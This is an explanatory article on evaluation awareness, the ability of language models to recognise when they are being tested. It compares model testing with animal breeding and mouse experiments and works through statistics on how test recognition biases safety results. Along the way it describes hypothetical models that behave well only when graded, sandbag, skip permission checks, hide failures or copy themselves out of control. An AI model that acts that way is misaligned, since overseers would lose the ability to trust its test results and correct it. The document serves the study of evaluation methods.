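# Evaluation awareness and the advantage of testing AI models over testing animals

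## Testing animals and testing language models

Evaluation awareness is the ability of an AI model to tell that it is being tested rather than used in the ordinary way. It matters mostly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because their developers rely on tests to learn how a model tends to behave before they release it. If the model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there may not reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere. But developers, unlike animal breeders and trainers, can copy their subject, return it to an earlier state and run the same trial thousands of times. Researchers disagree about how useful these tools are once the model can recognise the trial.

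### A breeder's problem

A breeder who wants calm animals cannot select for calmness directly. Calmness is a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations, and nobody can see it in a sleeping fox. So the breeder has to set up a test, watch how each animal behaves, and breed from the ones that do best. The breeder leaves to chance any part of the disposition that the test misses.

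The best-known example is the farm-fox experiment at Novosibirsk, in Siberia, which the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. Belyaev suspected that the floppy ears, curled tails and patchy coats common among domestic species were by-products of selection for a single trait, friendliness toward people. He started with 30 male silver foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a commercial fur farm in Estonia, and selected for tameness alone. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999), written by the colleague who later led the work, describes the test. When a pup was one month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke and handle it. The experimenter did this once with the pup in a cage and once with it loose in an enclosure with other pups, where it could approach either the person or the other pups. Experimenters repeated the test monthly until the pup was six or seven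 months old.

The team graded each fox at seven or eight months old. Foxes that fled or bit went into Class III, those that tolerated petting but showed no warmth went into Class II, and those that wagged their tails and whined at the experimenters went into Class I. By the sixth generation the team had to add a higher grade, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do.

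Trut reports that in the later years the team typically let no more than 4 or 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females breed. Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, gives a rougher figure, the tamest tenth of the hundreds of foxes tested in each generation. The elite made up 18 percent of pups by the tenth generation, 35 percent by the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent of the population by 1999. Reaching that share took 40 years and 45,000 foxes. Foxes breed once a year, which limits how fast selection can work, and Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* counts 58 generations by early 2017. In the late 1990s the team could no longer pay for feed and cut the herd from 700 animals to 100.

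The speed of the early change should be discounted slightly. Dugatkin describes the founders as in effect wild, but Trut says that fur farmers had been keeping foxes since the start of the century and that the founders were already tamer than their wild relatives. This affects estimates of how fast domestication can go, but not the role of the test, which determined which foxes had descendants in every generation.

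### Tests in the making of a language model

Developers of language models meet the breeder's problem twice, once while they train a model and again when they decide whether to release it.

In training, a model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader is comparable to the experimenter who gives an animal food, and the adjustment is comparable to breeding. According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI tracks signs of misbehaviour from one training step to the next during this phase and uses them in deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run.

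Developers run fixed sets of tests on a model before release, and repeat them on successive models to compare them. OpenAI's tests check, among other things, whether a model working as an agent (carrying out a long task with software tools) gets around an explicit refusal of permission, hides an obstacle that kept it from finishing, or takes destructive actions. The company combines the results with adversarial testing and observations from training and internal use when it decides what to deploy. Like the breeder, it acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, "so we rely on proxies".

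Trut's team deliberately did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that a high score would reflect inheritance rather than practice. A model's developer can't separate disposition from training in this way, because training produces the disposition. If the training tasks look like the release tests, a high score may come from a broad tendency to behave well or from long practice at that sort of task, and the developer can't tell which from the score alone.

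The philosopher Müller, in the journal *Moral Philosophy and Politics*, takes the comparison with animals further and proposes treating AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, as a problem of domestication. Müller thinks the rival project of building machines that are moral agents in their own right faces a dilemma: machines will fall short of full moral agency, which includes the ability to question and revise the rules one lives under, but machines that merely apply rules are not moral agents. People have nonetheless lived safely for millennia with animals that lack moral agency. A dog can learn not to bite the postman without understanding why biting is wrong, and its owner is responsible if it does. Müller thinks AI systems can acquire the same "moral competence", with humans setting the rules and bearing the responsibility.

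The analogy may not hold as well for later models as for GPT-3, the language model Müller had in mind, because a current model can reason at length about what a task is for and who is likely to be checking it. Even if one accepts the whole proposal, someone still has to test whether the domestication has worked.

### What a test has to show

A behavioural test is a situation that someone arranges to see what a subject does and infer how it behaves elsewhere. In a driving test, for example, the examiner watches forty minutes of driving mainly to judge how the learner will drive in the years to come. For a language model, those years correspond to deployment, when people or systems use the model because they want its output, not to test it.

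The inference can fail because the experiment lacks internal validity or external validity. Internal validity concerns whether an experiment shows what caused its result. Suppose a gardener fertilizes half of her tomato plants and those plants grow better, but they also get more sun. She cannot tell whether the fertilizer or the sun made the difference. External validity concerns whether the result holds outside the experiment. A diet may work well in a clinic, where the kitchen prepares every meal, but fail in patients' homes.

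The fox researchers worked hard on internal validity. To find out whether tameness came from genes or upbringing, they gave newborn pups to foster mothers and transplanted embryos between vixens that reacted differently to people. They concluded that genes accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in the foxes' defensive response to an experimenter. Their evidence on external validity was anecdotal. Trut mentions that several tame foxes escaped from the farm for days and all came back, and that the few pups researchers raised at home or in the laboratory grew up good-tempered and devoted. These reports are encouraging, but they cover only a handful of animals, and the researchers did not set out to check the hand-feeding test this way.

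For language models, internal validity is easier to achieve than external validity, because a tester can change one sentence of a prompt and hold everything else fixed. External validity can fail even when the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had exposed failures that the pre-deployment tests missed. Those tests had not covered enough of the situations the model would encounter. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures before restoring limited use. Evaluation awareness adds a different threat, since a test that covers the right situations could still mislead if the model recognizes it as a test.

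### Recognising, saying and acting

Discussions of evaluation awareness often conflate three things that don't always occur together: recognising a test, saying that one has recognised it, and acting on that recognition. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to keep them separate. A waiter, for example, may realise that a customer is a restaurant critic. He may or may not tell the kitchen, and either way he may take extra trouble over her meal or serve her like anyone else.

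Only the first of these is evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a capability, and sets aside whether a model tends to wonder about tests unprompted and to act on its conclusion. When a model states in its written reasoning that it seems to be in a test, researchers call this verbalised awareness. It is the easiest sign of awareness to collect, because anyone can search the text for it.

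If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention being tested, that is also only weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six openly available models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In all six, the probe could tell test questions from real users' messages better than chance. Yet when the researchers gave the models a thousand questions from a test of honesty, a second model, acting as judge, found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses. The probe's success does not prove, however, that the models make any use of the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

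A model's actions can also change independently of what it says about being tested. Feng and colleagues found a set of units in one model, QwQ-32B, whose activity changed when its reasoning mentioned being tested. When they held those units at their usual level, the mentions almost disappeared. The model also refused fewer harmful requests, even in runs where it had never mentioned a test. The researchers attribute only 4 to 10 percent of the drop in refusals to the missing mentions. About half of the drop occurred because the units directly make refusal more likely, and holding them reduced that effect. This is a reason not to read the whole drop as the model relaxing once it no longer believed it was being tested.

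Recognizing a test also doesn't have to change a model's behavior. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found no significant difference when they told AI agents only that they were in an evaluation. Telling the agents what the evaluation was meant to measure had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. At least some models may be influenced more by what they believe a test is looking for than by the belief that they are being tested.

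### Two ways to score recognition

Since recognition comes in degrees, researchers need a number for it. Suppose a model reads ten transcripts, five from tests and five from real use, and rates each from 0 to 100 for how much it looks like a test. In order of rating, the results are these:

| Rating | 90 | 85 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | test | real | test | test | test | real | real | test | real | real |

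The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen real interaction. Five tests and five real interactions make 25 pairs. The real interaction at 85 is rated above four of the tests, and those at 50 and 40 are each rated above the test at 30, so the model puts 6 pairs in the wrong order and 19 in the right order. The AUROC is 19/25, or 0.76. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0. Li and colleagues chose this measure because it requires no cut-off and does not depend on the proportion of tests in the sample. The twelve models they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

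A model that behaves differently in tests does need a cut-off, though, because at some point it has to treat the situation as either a test or a real interaction. The detection margin measures how well it can tell the two apart. It is the share of tests correctly called tests minus the share of real interactions wrongly called tests, at the cut-off that makes this difference largest. In the example, the best cut-off lies between 50 and 60. Four of the five tests and one of the five real interactions fall above it, so the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Statisticians call this quantity Youden's J. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) notes that random guessing gives a J of 0 whatever the mix of cases, and that accuracy is (J + 1)/2 when tests and real interactions are equally common. In the example, accuracy is 0.8, since the model classifies eight of the ten transcripts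 correctly.

The margin has a practical use that the AUROC lacks. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) shows that when an imperfect judge compares how often two models do something, the judge shrinks the true difference by exactly this factor. Similar algebra applies to a model that acts on its own guesses. Let *t* be the share of tests it takes for tests and *f* the share of real interactions it takes for tests. Suppose it misbehaves at rate *a* when it believes that it is in a test and at rate *b* when it does not. Then

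misconduct in tests = *ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*

misconduct in real use = *fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*

and the second exceeds the first by (*t* − *f*)(*b* − *a*). Take the model in the example, and let it misbehave 10 percent of the time when it thinks the situation is real and never when it thinks it is a test. The tester will see misconduct in 2 percent of trials, and users will meet it in 8 percent of theirs. The calculation assumes that nothing else about tests affects the model's conduct, which is generous. It also shows that both ingredients are necessary. With no recognition, or with no tendency to act on it, the gap is zero.

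### What perfect control is still worth

Running more trials, even ten thousand, would make the 2 percent figure in that example more precise, but it would still be the wrong figure for users. The same problem affects the whole testing advantage, meaning everything a tester can do with a model but not with an animal: copy it, reset it, repeat a trial exactly, change one detail, record everything and intervene inside it. How useful are perfect repeatability and control if the model knows it is being tested?

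One view is that the advantage stands, because a tester with that much control can study how models recognise tests and design around it, which no breeder could do with animals. Another is that recognition cancels the advantage, because repeating a test the model recognises only gives more evidence about how it behaves in tests. The middle view is that the advantage changes but survives, so test results are still useful for some purposes, such as comparing models, but claims about behaviour in deployment need separate evidence from deployment.

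## The case that AI models are far easier to test than animals

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a forceful case for the testing advantage in a late 2023 essay called "AI is easy to control", and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Byrnes (2023), a more pessimistic researcher, quotes the essay at length in a reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Much of Belrose and Pope's confidence comes from comparing AI models with children. They write that parents have only "crude and error-prone tools", because they can't observe and modify what goes on in a child's brain. Training pets, like raising children, also seems to them "much harder than training a friendly AI", a line that *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* highlights.

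Belrose and Pope write that researchers can run large numbers of experiments on an AI model in many simulated environments, with and without some change to its internal workings. Researchers can reset the AI's "memories" before each experiment, which makes the experiments "perfectly reproducible" and stops the AI from adapting to what the researchers do. Belrose and Pope contrast this with experiments in psychology and social science, where subjects remember earlier experiments.

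A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, makes the comparison with animals directly. It treats Claude Opus 4.5 as a current model, so it dates from late 2025 at the earliest. The post responds to Yudkowsky and Soares, who liken training a model to natural selection and point out that people use contraception even though evolution selected them for reproduction. It argues that selective breeding is a closer match, because breeders and developers both choose the environment and decide what to reward. Dogs suggest that selective breeding can work. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands and lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted.

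The author expects training to work better than breeding because a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers, uses the training examples to calculate a correction to each number. A current model can also give a decent list of what people want from a companion, a concept that a dog's genome doesn't contain. The post is about shaping models rather than testing them, and it doesn't discuss whether a model might recognise the environments its developers chose. But the author ends by saying that no analogy can replace studying how models behave in practice.

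### Copies

A trained model is a large file of numbers, and a copy of the file is the same model. If two laboratories give their copies the same text and fix the random choices that go into each answer, they should get the same answer, except where their hardware rounds numbers slightly differently.

Inbred laboratory mice are the closest animal equivalent to copies of a model. Breeders mate brothers with sisters for so many generations that the mice become what *On the incongruity between developmental plasticity and methodological rigidity* calls "virtual genetic copies". If these mice behaved alike wherever they were tested, being able to copy a model would be less of an advantage.

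Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999), in *Genetics of mouse behavior*, checked whether they do. The researchers tested eight strains of mice at the same time in Portland, Albany and Edmonton. One strain was a knockout, meaning that its mice lacked a working copy of a particular gene. The laboratories matched their equipment, their procedures and as much of the animals' surroundings as they could. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* sets out the six-day schedule:

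| Day | Test |
|---|---|
| 1 | Movement in an open arena |
| 2 | Exploring a raised maze with open and enclosed arms |
| 3 | Balancing on a rotating rod |
| 4 | Swimming to a visible platform |
| 5 | Increase in movement after an injection of cocaine |
| 6 | Choosing between alcohol and tap water |

All three laboratories also compared mice that had arrived by shipment with mice reared on site, in case the journey mattered.

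Crabbe later explained in the National Research Council's *Plenary Lecture* (2004) that he and his colleagues had each seen reliable differences between strains in their own laboratory and wanted to know whether those differences would hold in the others. Many did. Genes explained 30 to 80 percent of the variation in behaviour, according to *Gene-environment interaction in programming hippocampal plasticity*, and the experiment confirmed several known differences between strains. But for movement in the arena, behaviour in the maze and body weight, the laboratory explained roughly 16 to 33 percent of the variation that the other factors did not explain.

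In the experiment, the differences between strains changed from one laboratory to another. *Moderate Neonatal Stress Decreases Within-Group Variation in Behavioral, Immune and HPA Responses* recounts that in the maze, the knockout mice were more active than normal mice in Portland, tended to be less active in Albany, and were no different in Edmonton. A researcher working only in Portland would have concluded that losing the gene makes mice more active. If the difference between laboratories were constant, with all the mice in Edmonton a little more active, for example, researchers could still rank the strains. Wahlsten writes on the University of Alberta's *Mouse Behaviour* page that people sometimes take it on faith that the difference is constant.

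Later work found similar reversals. In *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, one of two strains explored a new object for much longer than the other in Giessen and for less time in Zürich. For most measures, however, the laboratory affected the size of the difference but not its direction. *A multi-lab experimental assessment reveals that replicability can be improved* offers a partial remedy. It estimates how much the effect of a mouse's genes tends to vary between laboratories, so that researchers can allow for this variation when they judge a result from a single laboratory. This makes their conclusions more cautious but doesn't show what caused the variation. Crabbe likewise says of his own experiment that the environment can alter the effect of a gene even when nobody can identify which part of the environment is responsible.

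Testers of language models can also get different results if they use different instructions, software tools or settings. But these are all text and numbers, so one laboratory can send them to another, which it cannot do with the smell of a room or the way a technician picks up a mouse.

### Resets

The elevated plus-maze shows why it is hard to test an animal twice. The maze is a raised cross with two open arms and two enclosed ones. Rodents like to explore but tend to avoid bright, exposed places, so researchers treat an animal that ventures onto the open arms as less anxious. But the animal learns something about the maze the first time. *Variation in the onset of CO2-induced anxiety in female Sprague Dawley rats* describes a known pattern called one-trial tolerance, in which behaviour on the open arms changes between the first and second exposures and then stays much the same.

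In that experiment, the researchers put each rat in the maze twice before testing it once under each treatment. This is a sensible way to compare treatments, but every rat already knew the maze when it was tested, so researchers can't use the results to learn how a rat reacts to an unfamiliar danger.

The effect of experience depends partly on the equipment. Tucker and McCabe (2017), in *Behavior of Male and Female C57BL/6J Mice Is More Consistent*, gave mice five trials, daily or weekly, in either the plus-maze or the elevated zero maze, a ring with open and enclosed stretches. On the first trial, the mice travelled about the same distance in both mazes, but over repeated trials their behaviour was more consistent in the zero maze. Researchers can therefore reduce the effect of experience by choosing a better test, but they have to measure the effect for each test.

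A tester can run every trial on a language model as if it were the first. Ordinary use does not change the model's weights, so the model keeps nothing from an earlier exchange except text that someone gives it again. If the tester starts a new session and clears any stored notes, the model is the same subject as before.

Byrnes thinks this depends on how current language models work. He expects the most powerful future AI to learn as it goes instead, as brains do. Solving a problem or reading a newspaper would change the system, which would put the previous day's experiments in question. A tester could keep experiments repeatable by saving a copy of such a system and returning to it each time. But the system in use would soon differ from the saved copy, so the tester would have precise results about an out-of-date version.

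### One moment, one change

Testers can save a model's situation as well as the model, so they can return to any point in a trial. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files at step 40 of a long task. The tester can go back to step 39 and let the model continue a hundred times. If it deletes the files in three of those runs, the original deletion was an unlikely outcome, though it will still happen to users occasionally. If it deletes them in ninety, something in the first 39 steps made deletion likely, and the tester can branch from earlier steps to find out where. With agents, the tester has to restore the files and software as well as the text, and can't restore a live website that has changed since the original run.

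No one can do this with a dog that has bitten a child. The owner may suspect that the child pulled its tail, or that a noise had already frightened the dog, but cannot rerun the afternoon without the noise.

The tester can also change a single detail. If the agent's instructions said "clear out the old folder", the tester can replace "clear out" with "tidy", keep every other word, and see whether the files survive. Hsu and Arnesen used this kind of control to vary what they told agents about an evaluation. Animal researchers do something similar with knockout mice, changing one gene and keeping the rest of the animal as constant as possible. But they can't hold constant everything that happens to a mouse between birth and the test, and in the three-laboratory experiment these differences were enough to change the result.

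### Records and internals

Testers can record every word a language model reads and writes and every command it gives to a tool, then use the record years later to answer new questions. Animal researchers have video, which someone has to watch and score. In the rat experiment, a second observer rescored half of the maze trials, and the two observers' scores correlated at 0.82 for time on the open arms and 0.83 for entries into them. The observers agreed well, but some of the variation in the data still came from them. The record of a model's actions has no such error, although having someone judge whether a recorded action was deceptive, for example, introduces similar error.

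A tester who has a model's file can also read and change the model's internals. Byrnes agrees with Belrose and Pope about this, though he disputes most of their essay's conclusions. Anyone who trains a language model can view all of its weights and activations and change it with gradient descent. Even a mouse has far too many neurons for researchers to measure and manipulate all of them in real time. Access to a model's internals lets a tester look for signs that the model represents its situation as a test, or alter that representation while the model runs.

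Having access to a model's internal numbers doesn't mean understanding them, though. If a model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, Byrnes says, it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it didn't answer "banana". Engineers, by contrast, could probably explain quite quickly why an aeroplane pitches to the left in thin air. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* calls access to the numbers a reason for hope, and the slow pace of research into what they mean a reason to temper that hope. Neither objection weakens the comparison with animals, since nobody can read a dog's intentions from its neurons either, but both undermine the idea that a tester could skip behavioural tests and check a model's intentions by inspection.

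Outside testers who use a model through its developer's service can usually start fresh sessions, repeat trials and change the wording of prompts, but they can't open the model file.

### The price of a small difference

These powers matter most when a tester is looking for something small. Suppose a developer retrains a model that takes a forbidden shortcut in half of its trials, and hopes that the rate has fallen to 45 percent. A few dozen trials of each version will not settle it, because chance alone often produces a difference of that size. The standard formula for the number of trials of each version is

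*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm, whether a rise or a fall, to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the change if it is real. With rates of 0.50 and 0.45, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 trials of each version and 3,120 in all.

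With animals, that means 3,120 subjects if experience spoils the test, because each can be tested only once. If each spent five minutes in the apparatus, as the rats did in the maze, the trials alone would take 260 hours. The Siberian fox farm, at its average pace, would have needed nearly three years to breed that many animals. Sharing the work among several laboratories would save time but bring back the problem that Crabbe and colleagues found. Animal researchers often use far fewer subjects, partly because a measure such as seconds on an open arm carries more information than a yes or no, and partly because they look for larger differences. One reason they tend to do so is that small differences take so many animals to detect.

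For a model, the same experiment takes 3,120 runs, many of which can happen at once. At an assumed ten cents a run, it would cost $312. A long task with software tools might cost five dollars a run, or $15,600 in all, which is not trivial but would still be a small part of a large developer's budget.

Changing one thing at a time can reduce the number further. Suppose the tester wants to know the effect of rewording an instruction, and the model always responds the same way to the same situation. The tester runs each situation once with the old wording and once with the new. If the new wording prevents the shortcut in 5 percent of situations and never causes it, about 155 situations are enough for the same 80 percent chance of detection. If it prevents the shortcut in 10 percent and causes it in another 5 percent, the tester needs about 470. Most of the trials in the first calculation were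 needed to average out differences between trials, whereas here the tester compares each situation with itself. Researchers sometimes use animals as their own controls in the same way, but only after dealing with what the animal learned the first time.

However, trials that are easy to run can make testers overconfident. Running one prompt 1,560 times shows very precisely how the model responds to that prompt, which is a bit like testing 1,560 mice in a single laboratory. To learn about a kind of situation, the tester has to sample many examples of it, because repeating one example adds less information than testing new ones. Suppose a tester writes 156 situations and runs each ten times, and results from the same situation have a correlation of 0.3. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3, or 3.7, so the 1,560 trials carry about as much information as 420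 separate situations each run once. Writing new situations is therefore often more useful than rerunning old ones.

### The premise

Most of these powers improve internal validity. The view also depends on external validity, meaning that the model's behavior in the test must be representative of its behavior in use.

Dog breeding met this condition almost automatically. A shepherd judged a sheepdog by its work with sheep, on the same hills where its offspring would work. According to the LessWrong post, dogs adapted to the environments people actually made for them, and models likewise learn behaviour suited to the training scenarios they meet. This is reassuring for dogs, because they went on to live in more or less the same environment that shaped them. A model's developer has to deliberately make the training environment similar to the one where the model will be used.

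Belrose and Pope reply that developers have full control over a model's "sensory environment". The model knows about its surroundings only what someone feeds into it, so in principle a tester could reproduce a real situation word for word and leave the model no way to tell the difference. Byrnes doubts that this gives developers much control over a system that can work things out for itself. He points out that a person can lie in bed staring into space and have an important new idea about string theory. Matching the input would still help a tester, though, because a model can't act on a difference between the test and the real situation if its input doesn't contain one.

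The LessWrong post suggests that behaviour may also carry over from tests to real use because training can connect it to a broad concept rather than to the details of particular scenarios. The post gives the example of a model that has learned to respond gently when a user's beliefs seem irrational and rooted in distress. If recognising distress triggers the gentle response, it should do so in both tests and real conversations. The post acknowledges that making such connections hold across every kind of situation is harder, and that models sometimes encourage a distressed user's delusions instead.

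Belrose and Pope's best reason for accepting the premise addresses the worst way it could fail, which is that a model behaves well in every test while secretly planning to do harm. Some part of the model's network would have to maintain the plan and keep it hidden, and that part would contribute nothing to the model's score during training. Gradient descent adjusts the whole network to improve the score, so they expect it to dismantle that part and repurpose it to raise the score. A parent or a dog trainer can't do this, because rewards and punishments act only on what the child or the dog lets them see.

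Byrnes objects that people can harbour a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. He guesses that this is because brains revise desires with a much cruder learning process than gradient descent, so his objection applies more to brain-like AI than to language models. If future systems are trained much as today's are, he finds many of the optimists' arguments "pretty plausible", though he says the same of many pessimistic ones.

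The argument is strongest against a plot that takes up a lot of the network and does nothing to raise the model's score in training. It is weaker against a simple habit of taking more care when a task looks as though someone will grade it. That habit might take up very little of the network, and it could well raise the score in training, where a grader scores nearly everything.

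## The case that recognising the test cancels the advantage

A model that takes more care when someone seems to be grading it would mislead a tester even if it had no secret plan. Suppose an agent checks its permissions only when a task looks like an exam. A tester could copy the agent, reset it and run an exam-like task a thousand times, and it would check its permissions every time. None of those runs would show that it skips the check on other tasks.

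People who make this argument disagree about how much of the advantage is lost. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about 2025 models that the safety organisation FAR.AI put online, claims that safety tests now give much weaker evidence about what models can do and whether they are aligned. A more radical claim is that no useful test is possible for the most dangerous situations.

### Situations that nobody can stage

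The LessWrong post that likened training to dog breeding was a response to people who liken it to evolution. Defenders of the evolution analogy reply that breeding leaves out the most important step, a sudden growth in what the subject can do. Evolution gave people a taste for rich food and sex because, among hunter-gatherers, those tastes led to surviving children. Technology later gave people many more ways to satisfy them, including some that produce no children. Dogs never went through anything similar, because a pet dog can do little to change its surroundings, and neither could its ancestors.

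A language model might go through such a change. Today it answers questions and carries out tasks for people. A more powerful successor might be able to escape human control or run technology of its own, and some of these options might do more than being helpful to advance whatever goals it has acquired. The developer would like to know in advance what the model would do if it had these options.

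One approach is to give the model real power a little at a time, as a king might test a general whose loyalty he doubts by giving him a single battalion. But a general who would rebel with an army has every reason to obey while he has only a battalion, so the king learns very little from his obedience. The other approach is to stage a scene in which the model seems to have a chance to take over, but the model would have as little reason to believe it as a person told that they now rule the galaxy.

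Only the second of these failures involves evaluation awareness. The general knows that his battalion is real. He behaves well because a battalion is too small to rebel with, and he would do the same if he had never heard of loyalty tests. His test fails because of poor coverage, as OpenAI's tests did when they left out situations that its long-running model later encountered in use.

The emperor problem is the most severe form of recognition, and making the scene more realistic would not solve it, because the rarer a temptation is in real use, the more strongly its presence suggests a test. If one test in a hundred offers the model an unguarded chance to copy itself out of its developer's computers, and one real session in a million does, then meeting such a chance multiplies the odds that the model is in a test by 10,000, however well the tester has written the rest of the scene.

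This objection applies to fewer cases than it first seems to. Much of what developers worry about is common and mundane. Agents delete files, exceed their permissions and hide failures during ordinary office work, which a tester can set up with real software. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog ask of an alarming test transcript whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real deployment, and whether the model would act the same way outside the test. For deleted files, the answer to the first question is plainly yes, so only the second remains. A tester has trouble answering either question about a seizure of power.

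The general's example also suggests that small tests are more useful when they go badly. The king learns much more about whether to give the general an army if the general steals from the battalion's payroll than if he doesn't.

### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accepts a moderate version of the argument. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains why the company thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own initiative. The reasoning rests partly on the company's alignment assessment, a study of how a model tends to behave. One of the limitations it lists is headed "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

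Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company's models might recognise tests more consistently than its researchers think, which could weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't rule this out because its methods for measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect. The models might also understand the company's monitoring better than researchers believe, which would make it harder to be confident that they can't exploit gaps in it. And a model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities, to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

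None of this is a claim that recognition cancels the value of tests. Anthropic did raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", but it attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It is also making its tests more realistic, for instance by building them from transcripts of real internal work. Kumari reports that Anthropic also intends to maintain arguments that would still hold if the tests failed, such as those based on monitoring models while people use them.

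In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi disputes Anthropic's claim that evaluation awareness only partly undermines the alignment assessment. The blogger thinks it could undermine the assessment considerably, and much more if the model is actually dangerous.

A numerical example shows why that condition matters. Suppose a tester initially thinks a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and that a safe model always passes the test. If a dangerous model would pass only one time in ten, a pass lowers the tester's estimate to about 1 percent. If a dangerous model would recognise the test and pass nine times in ten, a pass lowers it only to 9 percent. The tester would then learn almost nothing from a pass, even if recognising the test had no effect on how safe models behave. An average over all the models a company has tested could therefore look reassuring even if it included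 a dangerous model that had recognised the test and passed.

thezvi has a related complaint about the way Anthropic sorts misalignment. The company distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears across a broad range of inputs and so ought to show up in training or testing, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. It is more confident that the risk from the pervasive kind is low. But the narrow condition could simply be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. A model of that sort would count as context-dependent and still misbehave through much of its working life.

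METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, had raised the same worry some months earlier when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed with the report about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, and thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also pointed to some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. Those missed cases are good evidence that the assessment was not sensitive enough, but weaker evidence that the model missed detection because it recognised the test, since a test can also miss misbehaviour by covering the wrong situations.

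METR later reviewed the August report too, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called its review relatively lightweight. The review can check the company's reasoning but can't independently measure how often the models recognise tests.

### Ten thousand runs that are worth thirty-five

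The argument depends on the statistical distinction between random error and bias. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error but not bias. For example, if a kitchen scale gives a slightly different reading each time, a cook who weighs the flour a hundred times and takes the average will get very close to the true weight. But if the scale also reads 50 grams light, the average will be about 50 grams light, however many readings the cook takes.

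Recognition biases a test by making misconduct rarer in trials than in deployment. A hypothetical model, for example, recognises 80 percent of tests and wrongly suspects a test in 10 percent of real use. It never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and it misbehaves 5 percent of the time otherwise. It fails to recognise 20 percent of tests, so the tester sees misconduct at a rate of 0.20 × 5 percent, or 1.0 percent. It suspects no test in 90 percent of real use, so users meet misconduct at a rate of 0.90 × 5 percent, or 4.5 percent. The test understates the deployment rate by 3.5 percentage points.

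If the tester now runs it 10,000 times, the random error in the result is about 0.1 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. This is a precise estimate of how often the model misbehaves in tests, but the true rate with users lies far outside that interval.

To see how little the runs are worth, compare them with trials that the model can't tell from real use. With *n* such trials, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the true rate of misconduct in deployment. The expected squared error of a very large biased test is the square of its bias. The two are equal when

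*n* = *p*(1 − *p*) / bias² = 0.045 × 0.955 / 0.035² ≈ 35

So 10,000 recognisable runs bring the tester about as close to the truth as 35 unbiased ones. The next table adds the random error back in to show what the tester gets for running more:

| Recognisable runs | Random error (points) | Bias (points) | Worth in unbiased trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 35 |
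| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 35 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 3.5 | 35 |

Nearly all the value is in the first hundred runs.

Thirty-five trials is not much evidence. At a true rate of 4.5 percent, they would turn up between one and two cases of misconduct on average, and none about one time in five. Rarer misconduct doesn't help the tester either. If the same model misbehaved 0.5 percent of the time instead of 5 percent when off its guard, the formula would give about 366 trials, but at that lower rate they would also turn up between one and two cases on average. With this level of recognition, even the largest possible test provides only about as much evidence as one or two cases of misconduct seen when the model doesn't recognise the test.

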